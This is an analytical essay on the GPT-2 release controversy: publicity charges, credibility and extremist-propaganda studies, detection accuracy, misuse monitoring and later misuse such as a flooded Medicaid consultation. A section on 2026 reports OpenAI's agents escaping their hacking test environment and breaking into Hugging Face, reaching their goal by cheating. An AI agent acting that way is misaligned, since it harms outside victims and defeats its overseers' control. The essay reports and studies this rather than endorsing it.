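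Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision and praised the attention it drew. His essay, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (Zelikman, 2019), was one of two opposed essays on the decision in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, and included a passage headed "Legislation Needs Hype". He argued that the field should practise on a case with limited consequences before it meets a worse one. He might have preferred a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. But he thought that a promise to wait for better laws would sound like a threat, and that a plain refusal to release the model had more emotional force.

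On this view, OpenAI was right to want attention, because the attention was meant to start the public discussion OpenAI had said it wanted. Evidence that OpenAI hoped for coverage therefore does little to prove the charge. Critics also have to show that it wanted the coverage for its own benefit, and that it would have published the model if not for that benefit.

### Whether it should have seen the headlines coming

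The Next Web made the fullest case that OpenAI mishandled the press, writing that "whether intentional or not, it manipulated the press." Half of OpenAI's email to journalists was about GPT-2, and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. The site considered these two different stories, and thought that by sending them together OpenAI had led reporters to write that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

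OpenAI replied that it had not meant journalists to think it knew GPT-2 was dangerous, only that it wasn't completely sure the model was safe. That is consistent with what it wrote in February. Its representatives also said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2. This is less convincing, because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in particular and given fear of malicious use as the reason. Reporters who connected the model with the danger were repeating a connection that OpenAI had made.

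OpenAI could also have predicted the press coverage. Clark had run communications before he took over policy, as Lipton pointed out, and OpenAI had seen earlier safety results become news. It could easily have added a sentence to the email saying that nobody had yet found the model to be dangerous, although editors looking for a headline might have ignored it.

OpenAI was not the only source of alarm. Howard had told The Verge that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out everyone else. He had helped develop the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. The articles were also often better than their headlines. In *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, a newsletter for language researchers, Ruder listed The Verge, Wired and The Register among outlets with "fear-mongering headlines", but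 Howard called The Verge's coverage thoughtful and thorough. The Next Web found most of the reporting quite deep, and blamed journalists as well as OpenAI for the headlines.

OpenAI tried to correct the impression. Its policy researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage joined a live panel with Anandkumar, Robert Munro and Stephen Merity. Charrington (2019) released the discussion as a podcast, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*, on 25 February. The Next Web reasonably doubted that people who had read the headlines would watch an hour of polite discussion. EFF, the digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI hinted at dangers without providing detailed analysis or academic access.

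The charge of carelessness has the most evidence of the four, but it is the least useful for judging OpenAI's motive, since a sincere and inexperienced policy team could have sent the same email.

### Whether OpenAI oversold the model

Critics who called GPT-2 ordinary usually meant its method, and nobody disputed that the method was ordinary. Even Howard, Lowe and Zelikman, who did not dismiss the work, agreed that OpenAI had taken a known design and made it larger. Lipton thought the results were good but unsurprising, and would have expected a similar step within a month or two from any of dozens of strong labs. He reasoned that withholding the model would achieve nothing unless OpenAI's technology was different from everyone else's, and he was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to think it was.

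Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could potentially be used to generate fake news and spread conspiracy theories, and asked whether people should therefore stop having babies. He labelled the post as trolling, but it contains a serious argument that many people can already write lies and nobody treats this as a reason to restrict who can write. Lowe's essay answers that argument without naming LeCun. Governments already hired thousands of people to post slanted comments, and an automatic system would let them run larger campaigns and let groups that could not afford to hire those people run their own. Lowe also disliked the sarcasm of prominent researchers because he thought students would copy it, as he had when he was a student.

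Lipton's own experience counts against the view that OpenAI invented the danger. In 2015 he had trained a model to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, and he had considered the risk real ever since. If he was right, OpenAI had been slow to recognize the threat more than it had exaggerated it.

In the opposing essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang (2019) observed that OpenAI had chosen the prompts as well as the best outputs. In the best-known sample, GPT-2 continues a report that scientists have found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Zhang suspected that such an absurd prompt made nonsense harder to notice. GPT-2 says the unicorns are named after their distinctive horn, then describes them as four-horned in the next sentence. Zhang judged that none of the published samples was good enough for a malicious person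 to use directly.

Zhang had compared the selected samples with what he took to be a page of unselected ones, but Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, told him that he had linked the wrong page. Zhang added a correction that weakened his case, acknowledging that the raw samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones than he had thought. Lowe gave OpenAI credit for publishing hundreds of raw samples and for stating how many tries each selected one had taken, which he had seldom seen in other papers, including his own. He still wanted to know how many prompts the researchers had tried.

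Zelikman used benchmarks to argue that the improvement was real. He relied on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a passage x of n words it is

perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

which is the inverse of the probability that the model gives, on average, to each correct next word. (The average here is a geometric mean.) Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right word with certainty would score 1. On LAMBADA, the test of supplying a passage's last word, OpenAI gave the best earlier perplexity as 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. So the typical probability on the correct word rose from about 1% to about 12%. Zelikman put people at roughly 1 to 2.

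On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the gain was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.48, or about 4%. The comparison understates GPT-2 somewhat, because the earlier record belonged to a model that Google and university researchers had trained on that collection, while GPT-2 had no special training for it. But GPT-2 was also about ten times as large, and between 2% and 9% of the WikiText data overlapped with its training data. Critics and admirers could each cite a benchmark in their favor. Neither benchmark measures how persuasive a fake news story is, so the scores show at most that OpenAI was right about the quality of the writing. In February, OpenAI had not measured the danger and did not claim to have.

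### Whether safety was an excuse to publish less

The last charge is that OpenAI wanted to stop sharing its research for ordinary competitive reasons and used safety as a respectable excuse to start withholding it. On this view, OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 even if it had thought the model harmless.

People made the accusation more often as a jibe than as an argument. One Twitter user told Clark that if OpenAI was already closing off its research, it might as well call itself "AIGatekeeper". Lowe noticed that the word "Open" in the company's name, its press attention and its connection to Elon Musk produced a particular kind of hatred. Zhang wrote that the announcement ended OpenAI's "love affair with open source", and feared that other labs would imitate it. But he accused nobody of bad faith, thanked OpenAI for its careful thought, and believed it was right to worry about misuse.

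Zhang objected that secrecy is the wrong remedy for technology like GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about the bomb does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to nuclear weapons. But a doctored photograph loses most of its power to deceive once people know that anyone can doctor photographs. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop has left society mostly unharmed. By this reasoning, publishing GPT-2 would have made people more sceptical and therefore safer.

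Zelikman doubted that the comparison held. He argued that people use pictures mostly to reinforce what words have already told them, whereas they communicate nearly everything through text. If machines could cheaply imitate whole crowds of commenters, he thought, greater public scepticism would not be enough. Websites would have to verify who their users were, or people would have to keep to small circles they already trusted, and either change would damage the open internet. He did favour giving the model to some non-profit institutions under contract for defined research, which is close to what OpenAI announced in May.

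Near the end of his essay, Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise and asked OpenAI to commit to publishing the model by a specific date. This is the most useful part of the essay for judging motive, because a lab that was afraid of being rushed could easily have agreed, while a lab that used safety as an excuse would have wanted to avoid it. OpenAI set no date that spring and gave only a loose one in August. That counts slightly in favour of the charge, although a lab that did not know how dangerous its model was might also have refused to name a date. OpenAI's decision to publish its method counts against the charge.

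### Why heavy coverage cannot reveal the motive

Much of the case against OpenAI runs backwards from the headlines: the decision produced enormous publicity, so OpenAI must have made it for publicity. But GPT-2 would have attracted heavy coverage under any of the four charges, and also if OpenAI had been entirely sincere and handled the press well. Suppose a lab in its position would get such coverage 95% of the time if it was chasing headlines and 90% of the time if it was honestly worried. A reader who began evenly divided between the two explanations would, on learning of the coverage, put the probability of headline-chasing at

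0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

These figures are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives much the same result. To learn about the motive, we need evidence that would differ depending on what OpenAI wanted.

| Evidence | Expected if headlines decided it | Expected if fear of misuse decided it | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Staff compare options by how much coverage each would bring | Staff compare options by how much harm each would do | A few recollections by staff |
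| Press plan | It stresses danger and omits doubts | It stresses doubts and tries to limit alarm | The email contained the doubts but mixed the model with general dangers |
| First outsiders to try the model | Reporters | Experts on misuse | Reporters, and no researchers that Gardner knew of |
| Comparable results | The lab withholds only what makes a good story | The lab also withholds risky work that nobody would write about | GPT had no such treatment, and it wrote less well |

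It is easier to study how different labs treated comparable results, because other people were building similar systems. Lowe mentions WaveNet, a DeepMind model that produced very realistic speech. One researcher had praised DeepMind for not making a similar fuss about it. Lowe replied that DeepMind's first release had not mentioned ethics, and that outsiders did not know what standards the other industrial labs applied. A lab that avoids publicity in this way may be modest or may not have considered the risk.

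GROVER is a closer match. Researchers at the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI announced this model, which resembled GPT-2, in May 2019 and used it to study how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI recorded in its August update that these researchers had not released the larger versions either. Their decision is some evidence that OpenAI's was reasonable, but it would be stronger evidence if they had made it before OpenAI did, since by May they had a famous example to follow.

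### What insiders have said

Howard noted that Brundage, lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, had since joined OpenAI and was heavily involved in the decision. That report, on how criminals and governments might exploit AI, had recommended that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence their work, and that they borrow methods from computer security. OpenAI did both with GPT-2, and even used that field's phrase "responsible disclosure". Brundage had argued publicly for such precautions before GPT-2 existed, so he probably did not think of them as a way to promote it. But the report also recommended involving a wider range of experts, which is hard to reconcile with showing the model to reporters and not to researchers.

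Nick Cammarata, who studied the inner workings of models at OpenAI, described the internal debate to Zelikman while the controversy was fresh. He said staff had discussed at length whether to release GPT-2 and its successors. In his experience, people who initially supported release tended to favour it less strongly after thinking through the benefits and safety concerns. He was sad that hobbyists and start-ups had missed the chance to build on the model, but thought OpenAI had acted responsibly so far. He was writing for publication about his own employer, so some loyalty is to be expected, but his regret about the lost uses suggests that staff saw a real downside to withholding the model.

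Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, a rival lab, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing it to financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose everything by being wrong about when. Clark had come to distrust policies that depend on a confident forecast of one particular danger. His admission of an error of judgement is some evidence of candour. But anyone who had staged the episode for publicity would also prefer to remember it as an honest mistake, and Clark still works in a field where people's belief in his warnings matters.

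Journalists have since obtained better sources. Karen Hao published a profile of OpenAI in February 2020, and The Next Web (2020) highlighted her finding that the company tied employees' pay to its Charter. OpenAI had predicted in the Charter that it would publish less, so employees had a financial reason to act on that prediction, whatever they thought of GPT-2. They could be cautious for this reason without wanting press coverage, though this is not quite the same as fearing the model.

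The emails from Musk's lawsuit that bear on openness and announcements date from 2015 and 2016, too early to show any plan for GPT-2's launch. The notes of Dario Amodei, who was then one of OpenAI's research leaders and now runs Anthropic, might be more useful. According to Tech Brew's summary, a 2026 New Yorker investigation used more than 200 pages of them, along with secret memos by Ilya Sutskever, to argue that OpenAI abandoned its safety commitments as it grew. That charge concerns later years and could be true whatever OpenAI's reasons were in February 2019.

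### The charge returns in 2026

In July 2026 a security breach revived the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

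John Thickstun, an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell, urged people to distrust this account. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, he called it mainly a public-relations story and said that OpenAI had been running the same campaign since it announced GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI openly says its technology is dangerous, and thereby implies that it is powerful, deserves large investments and should give the company a privileged position with regulators.

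Thickstun agreed that language models were getting good at finding security flaws, and expected this to make systems more secure overall, provided defenders had models as good as the attackers'. He did not deny that the break-in had happened, but he objected to how OpenAI framed it. The newspaper's own writer went further and claimed that nobody had cared about the breach until OpenAI publicised it.

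The order of events counts against the stronger version of the charge. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. The programmer Willison recounts that OpenAI identified itself five days later. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI seems to have learned of its own part only some days after Hugging Face's report, so OpenAI did not choose to start this story. It could still choose its words, and "unprecedented" impresses investors, but staying silent would have been a serious risk once Hugging Face had published evidence of the attack and involved the police.

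METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation to accompany OpenAI's own account of what had gone wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Also Happened*, considered METR's findings alarming but thought the investigation covered only part of the problem. He also complained that OpenAI was releasing news of further incidents slowly, with few details, on Friday afternoons, when companies publish news they want to go unnoticed. A company that treats its models' misbehaviour as advertising would not normally do that. Perhaps OpenAI welcomed one frightening story but not dozens, but then anyone who holds the publicity theory has to explain why the company both sought attention and avoided it.

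Thickstun's doubts about framing had more support. Many outlets wrote that the agents had "gone rogue". In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agents had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the term on similar grounds. Astral Codex Ten replied that a system which pursues its assigned goal by means nobody intended is exactly what researchers had been warning about. Their disagreement about what the attack means doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

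Using GPT-2 as a precedent also means assuming a motive for withholding it, which people have argued over since 2019. The Hugging Face statement may be the latest case of a habit if OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity, but if it acted out of fear, the two announcements have little in common except that both were alarming. Someone who has already relied on the 2019 decision to interpret the 2026 statement also can't use that statement to prove what OpenAI wanted in 2019.

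The two episodes differ most in what outsiders could check. In February 2019 OpenAI was predicting a danger, and it controlled who saw the full model. In 2026 there was a victim with its own records. That April, Anthropic had also restricted access to a model, Mythos, because of its hacking ability. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* cited GPT-2 as a reason for doubt and noted that Anthropic stood to benefit from seeming to have a brilliant model. It still took the warning seriously, partly because Google, a direct competitor, had joined the effort to fix the flaws that Mythos found. OpenAI had no such outside support when it announced GPT-2.

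## What testing and monitoring found about misuse

When people argued about GPT-2 in February 2019, nobody had measured how dangerous it was. Over the next nine months, OpenAI and its partners tested whether readers believed the model's text, whether extremists could adapt it and whether software could detect it. OpenAI's staff also watched online forums for signs that someone planned to abuse it. The results help show whether OpenAI's fear was correct, but whether it was reasonable depends on what OpenAI could have known in February.

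### What OpenAI could have known in February

In February OpenAI had samples of its model's writing, including the fake product reviews, and knew in general terms how people manipulate opinion online. It did not report surveying readers, testing a detector or studying who might want such a tool.

There was already good evidence that people wanted to mass-produce text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour or block particular websites. Weiss reports in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that the commission received about 22 million comments, and that more than 21 million of them showed signs of simple search-and-replace programs, which fill the slots of a template with synonyms. A sentence with eight slots and three options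 for each has 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, but they all share the same structure, which let researchers identify the comments afterwards. GPT-2 uses no template, so the same method would not have identified its text.

The case is also a reason to doubt the danger, because the campaigners put millions of comments on the public record with a far cruder tool. It was unclear how much a better one would have helped them.

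In 2025, OpenAI said it had been too cautious with GPT-2. Miles Brundage conceded that releasing the model would probably have been fine, but denied that this made releasing it responsible given what was known at the time. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned against concluding that OpenAI had simply looked silly without first understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

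Brundage was defending his own work, but his distinction is sound. OpenAI could not undo publication, so waiting a few months for evidence was easy to justify. Its lack of a plan for getting that evidence is harder to justify, because in February OpenAI named no test that would change its mind.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain ran the most informative tests. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article about North Korea, had it write a continuation, and asked people whether the result was credible. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), the journal article on this work, appeared a year after OpenAI released the full model.

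The researchers first tested articles that a person had picked from GPT-2's output. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged such articles credible, compared with 83% for real newspaper articles. OpenAI said the selection was meant to imitate a real disinformation campaign, whose staff can throw away bad drafts. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real articles.

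According to the methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the surveys began on 24 July 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 125 people read each version. Solaiman and colleagues describe the selection in two ways, as the best three or four of 20 outputs and as the best two or three of 25. Either way, a person discarded at least 80% of the model's outputs. The result is therefore evidence of what a propagandist with some patience could do, and much weaker evidence about fully automatic spam.

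Kreps and McCain then removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the sum to a score between 1 and 10. Since the sum can run from 3 to 12, a linear conversion would subtract 2, so the average rating can be calculated from the score.

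| Model | Mean credibility (1–10) | Gain over the next smaller model | Implied average rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – | 2.69 |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 | 2.97 |

The full model's output, with no one selecting the best samples, scored about 3 out of 4 on each question. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and some suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written it.

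Readers' comments help explain why errors lowered the ratings so little. One reader of a story by the smallest model tested objected that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many who noticed mistakes explained them away and rated the story by whether it seemed plausible. One reader of the full model's story wrote that all bets were off with Donald Trump as president. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that believability mattered more to readers than accuracy and varied less between model sizes.

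All the stories in this experiment came from one opening sentence on one subject, so they may not represent fake news in general. The researchers also surveyed readers of each model's stories separately, starting with the smallest model, so events in the news could have affected one group more than another. The readers were better educated than Americans as a whole and more likely to be women or Democrats. Kreps and McCain thought that better-educated readers might notice more errors, in which case the general public would find the stories even more credible.

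In their journal article, Kreps and colleagues confirm that people largely could not tell GPT-2's text from a human's, but add that reading it did little to change their views on policy. This is the best evidence that GPT-2 was less dangerous than its fluency suggested. It does not cover every use that OpenAI feared, since a phishing message has to fool someone only once, and a flood of fake comments can mislead officials about public opinion without persuading anyone who reads them.

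The experiments were not independent of OpenAI. Kreps paid for them from her own research funds, but she and McCain had early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and Brundage, who helped run the release, co-wrote the journal article. The experiments showed that fake articles could pass for real ones, which supported OpenAI's decision in February to withhold the full model. They also showed only a small gap between the two largest models, which supported the decision to release the full model in November.

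### Whether extremists could adapt the model

Kreps and McCain tested GPT-2 as OpenAI had trained it. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, of the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, tested whether an ideological group could fine-tune it to produce propaganda. Their study is an appendix to Solaiman and colleagues' report.

They assembled a collection of text for each of four ideologies. The white supremacist collection contained the manifestos of five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings and other attacks, and the jihadist Islamist collection contained several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. Recent Marxist-Leninist and anarchist manifestos were scarcer, so those collections relied on works such as Mao's *Little Red Book* and 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine. They fine-tuned a model on each collection and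 prompted it with the words "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They then used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt until they had four linked passages, and repeated the whole process about 50 times per model.

The researchers had no direct way to measure ideology, so they compared the most distinctive words in each model's output and used software to sort the texts by topic. The outputs grouped clearly by ideology, and the researchers concluded that GPT-2 "relatively quickly integrates the nuances of the ideology it is trained on".

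The examples the researchers printed are less impressive. The anarchist model produced a passage about income inequality that could have come from an economics blog. The jihadist model's call to support the caliphate broke down into nonsense about wiping coloured edges from someone's teeth. The white-supremacist model generated several lines of argument that the left must destroy Christianity, then returned to attacks on Islam. The researchers traced this to a manifesto in which the killer had set out his opponents' arguments to refute them.

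Newhouse and his colleagues thought such flaws might not matter much, because extremists often try to overwhelm the conversation under a video or a forum post, and a comment only has to be roughly on topic to help do that. But the researchers had not yet tested the texts on any readers, and planned to survey experts and laypeople later. They showed that someone could build such a tool, but not that it would recruit anyone. They also did not compare different sizes of GPT-2, so we can't tell from their study how much danger the largest model added.

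### How well software could detect the text

GPT-2's misuse would matter much less if websites could reliably filter out its text. OpenAI's first detector, published in May, was a simple program that classified texts by the words and pairs of words they contained. Half the test texts were real, so guessing would have scored 50%. When GPT-2 sampled from all possible words, the detector correctly classified 88% of texts for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 sampled from only the 40 most likely words at each step, the figures rose to 97% and 93%.

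In November OpenAI published a better detector, adapted from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy. It was less accurate on short texts, passing 90% only at around 70 words.

Whether 95% is good enough depends on how rare machine-written text is. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% come from a machine, and the detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, but it also accuses 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts. Only

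9,500 / (9,500 + 49,500) ≈ 16%

of the posts it flags are really fake. With 99.9% accuracy the share would be about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI wrote in August that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. In November it accepted that its detector was too weak to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and metadata, meaning information such as how fast an account posts and which other accounts share its internet address.

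A forger could also make detection harder. One of OpenAI's methods, which used GPT-2's own probabilities to judge whether a text was machine-written, was 83% to 85% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI fine-tuned the text-generating model on Amazon reviews. Newhouse and his colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply when they ran their extremist texts through the detector built for GROVER, a similar model. But that detector rarely flagged human writing, so they argued that even if it flagged only one or two percent of an account's posts, an expert would have reason to suspect a machine.

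Solaiman and colleagues describe a study in which the machine-written text that people found hardest to identify was the easiest for software to detect. The model had produced this text by choosing from a short list of likely words. Someone who adjusts the output to fool people may therefore make it easier for software to detect. In another study, untrained people correctly identified machine-written text 54% of the time, and 72% of the time with a tool that highlighted unexpected words.

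### OpenAI's reasoning for the last release

OpenAI reacted in opposite ways to the same kind of evidence in August and November. In August, when it released the 774-million-parameter model, it wrote that results such as the 72% credibility figure made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it wrote that the credibility scores made it "more inclined" to release the full model, because that model's score of 6.91 was only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter model's 6.72.

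Kreps and McCain reported that this small difference was not statistically significant, but they expected it to become so with more readers. They did not report the spread of the scores in their text. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 points, then with 200 readers per model the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points. The true gain from the larger model could therefore be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6 points, so it might have been nothing, or nearly as large as the gain from the previous step.

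An average is also a poor guide to what propagandists could do, because they would discard the weak stories. The full model's advantage was greatest among the best stories. Of its 200 readers, 38 gave a score of 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the 774-million-parameter model. These numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, but Solaiman and colleagues also write that the larger model's advantage was mainly in its peak performance.

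A more general problem with comparing each model only to the one before it is that small increases can add up. Going from 355 million parameters to 774 million added 0.65 to the credibility score, and going from there to the full model added 0.19. A developer that accepted any increase below 0.7 would have approved both steps, though together they added 0.84. With more steps, the total could grow much further without any step failing the test. Kreps and McCain did not test the 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released first, in February, so the total increase since then can't be calculated.

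OpenAI could reasonably answer that by November it could not withdraw the 774-million-parameter model, so it could only prevent the additional harm from the full model. Comparing the full model with what was already public is the right way to decide what to do next, but it cannot show that the whole series of releases was safe, because OpenAI's earlier releases had created the baseline.

OpenAI meant to fill this gap by watching what people did with the smaller models, but it released the full model only 11 weeks after the 774-million-parameter one. Solaiman and colleagues themselves write that building tools like GPT-2 into a malicious operation is a slow process, so 11 weeks without clear signs of misuse were little reassurance.

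OpenAI also said it was publishing the full model's weights to help people detect its output. Access to the weights does let researchers test detectors on fine-tuned versions, but OpenAI had already published sample outputs from all four models in May, and its best detector used a different model. GROVER's developers had argued that releasing large models helps defenders. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its detector could likewise help forgers evade it.

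The tests alone did not make a strong case for release, and OpenAI also relied heavily on the absence of visible misuse.

### Whom OpenAI watched

Solaiman and colleagues sort potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier is people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. They can still do damage, as internet users did when they goaded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting offensive tweets. People in the middle tier can program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The top tier is advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers who work for a state.

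OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, especially for spam and phishing, and a few who announced explicit plans, but no one sharing clearly malicious code. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Other users had built programs that let people run GPT-2 on Reddit and the chat service Discord. OpenAI saw potential for abuse in these programs but little immediate risk.

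Solaiman and colleagues blame media coverage for this talk, but they give no count of posts, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The decline by May fits their explanation, but it could also have happened because people tried the small public model and found it disappointing. If they are right, OpenAI's announcement gave the idea of misusing GPT-2 to some of the people OpenAI was worried about. OpenAI could have avoided this by withholding the model quietly, but it would then have lost the public discussion it said it wanted.

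Monitoring worked worst for the most dangerous group, top-tier actors. Solaiman and colleagues think these actors were the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but that their activities are "notoriously difficult to monitor". OpenAI could not spend much on tracking them and left that to governments and specialist companies. The report mentions that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but does not name the governments or explain their purposes. In *GPT2, Five Years On*, an online discussion of Jack Clark's 2024 essay about the decision, one contributor argues that more people, including some with links to governments, should track what AI systems can do. Such people might have seen more of what top-tier actors were doing than OpenAI could.

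OpenAI stated these limits openly, but others left them out. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of the August report, stated that the report "found no malicious uses" of the versions then available. OpenAI's own wording in November was weaker, and the company added that it could not be aware of all threats.

### Four explanations of the silence

OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which has at least four possible explanations: GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, few people wanted to misuse it, the delayed release prevented misuse, or people misused it without OpenAI noticing.

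The argument that GPT-2 posed little danger rests on its unreliability and on the finding that its stories barely changed readers' views. Solaiman and colleagues add that it was still difficult to produce convincing template messages consistently without a good deal of human supervision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That decision was about much stronger models, though, and a company can reclassify a risk for reasons other than new evidence.

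Low demand is another plausible explanation for how little misuse was found. The net neutrality comments showed that people can flood a website with crude programs, and those who want better text can hire writers. If so, GPT-2 could have done harm, but its likely abusers saw no need to learn how to use it. The forum posts fit this explanation well, since people discussed misuse but did almost no work towards it.

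The delay can explain only part of the lack of reported misuse. It could have prevented misuse of the full model before November, but not of the smaller models, which anyone could download. Kreps and McCain, writing for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, credited OpenAI with delaying the release so that it could monitor the model's use and put safeguards in place, but they did not show that either step had stopped anyone. If the delay had been the main thing preventing misuse, we would expect misuse to appear once OpenAI published the full model.

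How seriously to take the possibility of unseen misuse depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice it. Suppose that 20 groups were misusing GPT-2 and that OpenAI had a 5% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it would notice none of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If the chance of noticing each group were 30%, it would be

0.70²⁰ ≈ 0.08%.

If an observer initially thinks that 20 such groups are as likely as none, and OpenAI then reports that it has noticed nothing, the observer should lower the probability of 20 groups to about 26% in the first case and to less than 0.1% in the second. These figures are invented, but they match the difference between OpenAI's tiers fairly well. Amateurs who recruit and boast on public forums are easy to notice, so finding no sign of them is good evidence that there were few. A state intelligence service does not discuss its plans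 on those forums, so finding nothing there is little evidence about what it was doing.

The calculation also assumes that each group escapes notice for separate reasons. If they all escape for the same reason, such as nobody being able to tell GPT-2's text from a person's, the chance of missing all of them is higher than the formula gives. The responses of Kreps and McCain's readers suggest that this was a real possibility. More convincing text could do more harm and would also be less likely to be reported.

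### Later uses of GPT-2

Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate, soon tested whether people would notice machine-written text. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, days before OpenAI released the full model, he used GPT-2 to flood a public consultation about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho wanted federal permission to change its version of the programme, and federal law required officials to consider the public's comments.

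Weiss fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter model, which had been public since February, on comments from 21 earlier consultations about similar proposals. He replaced the names of other states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's. The model wrote about 179,000 comments. He read 2,082 of them, kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them from an old laptop. Some made legal and financial arguments like those that had persuaded courts to block such schemes elsewhere, and others described the illnesses of invented relatives.

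Weiss's computer was blocked after submitting 897 comments, but he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. His program wrote 55% of the consultation's 1,810 comments. Weiss then asked 108 people to distinguish a sample of the program's comments from the others. All of them had passed a test on more obvious examples, yet they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance.

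This was a demonstration. Weiss put a hidden code in every comment, and when the consultation closed he gave the agency a full list of the comments and withdrew them. He told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted federal agencies to understand the potential consequences of their policies. But a lobbyist could have submitted comments the same way and not withdrawn them.

Weiss's test suggests that OpenAI's monitoring could miss a large operation. Six days after his last comment, OpenAI reported in its final post that it had seen no instances of misuse. It could hardly have found him by watching extremist forums. One case doesn't show how many others went unseen, but it makes it plausible that OpenAI had a low chance of noticing each one, at least when the people involved worked alone and said nothing in public.

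The test also weakens the case for withholding the larger models. Weiss used the smallest version to do something very close to what OpenAI feared from the largest. He kept the comments to between 75 and 100 words because longer ones would have been more likely to show that a machine wrote them, and he rejected about half of those he read. A larger model would have saved him some of that reading and might have managed longer texts, but he did not need it for short comments on a familiar subject. Solaiman and colleagues describe a similar result from 2019, when researchers fine-tuned the same small model to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing.

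*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) collected tweets from 23 automated accounts that imitated real people. Ten of the accounts used GPT-2, and they contributed 3,711 tweets. Nearly half of those tweets came from an imitation of dril, a Twitter user, and four of the ten accounts imitated Donald Trump. Most had names that hinted at what they were, such as "gpt2_trump". The paper doesn't give the size of the GPT-2 models. OpenAI had published every size by the time of the study in August 2020, so these accounts don't show that anyone obtained a model OpenAI was still withholding.

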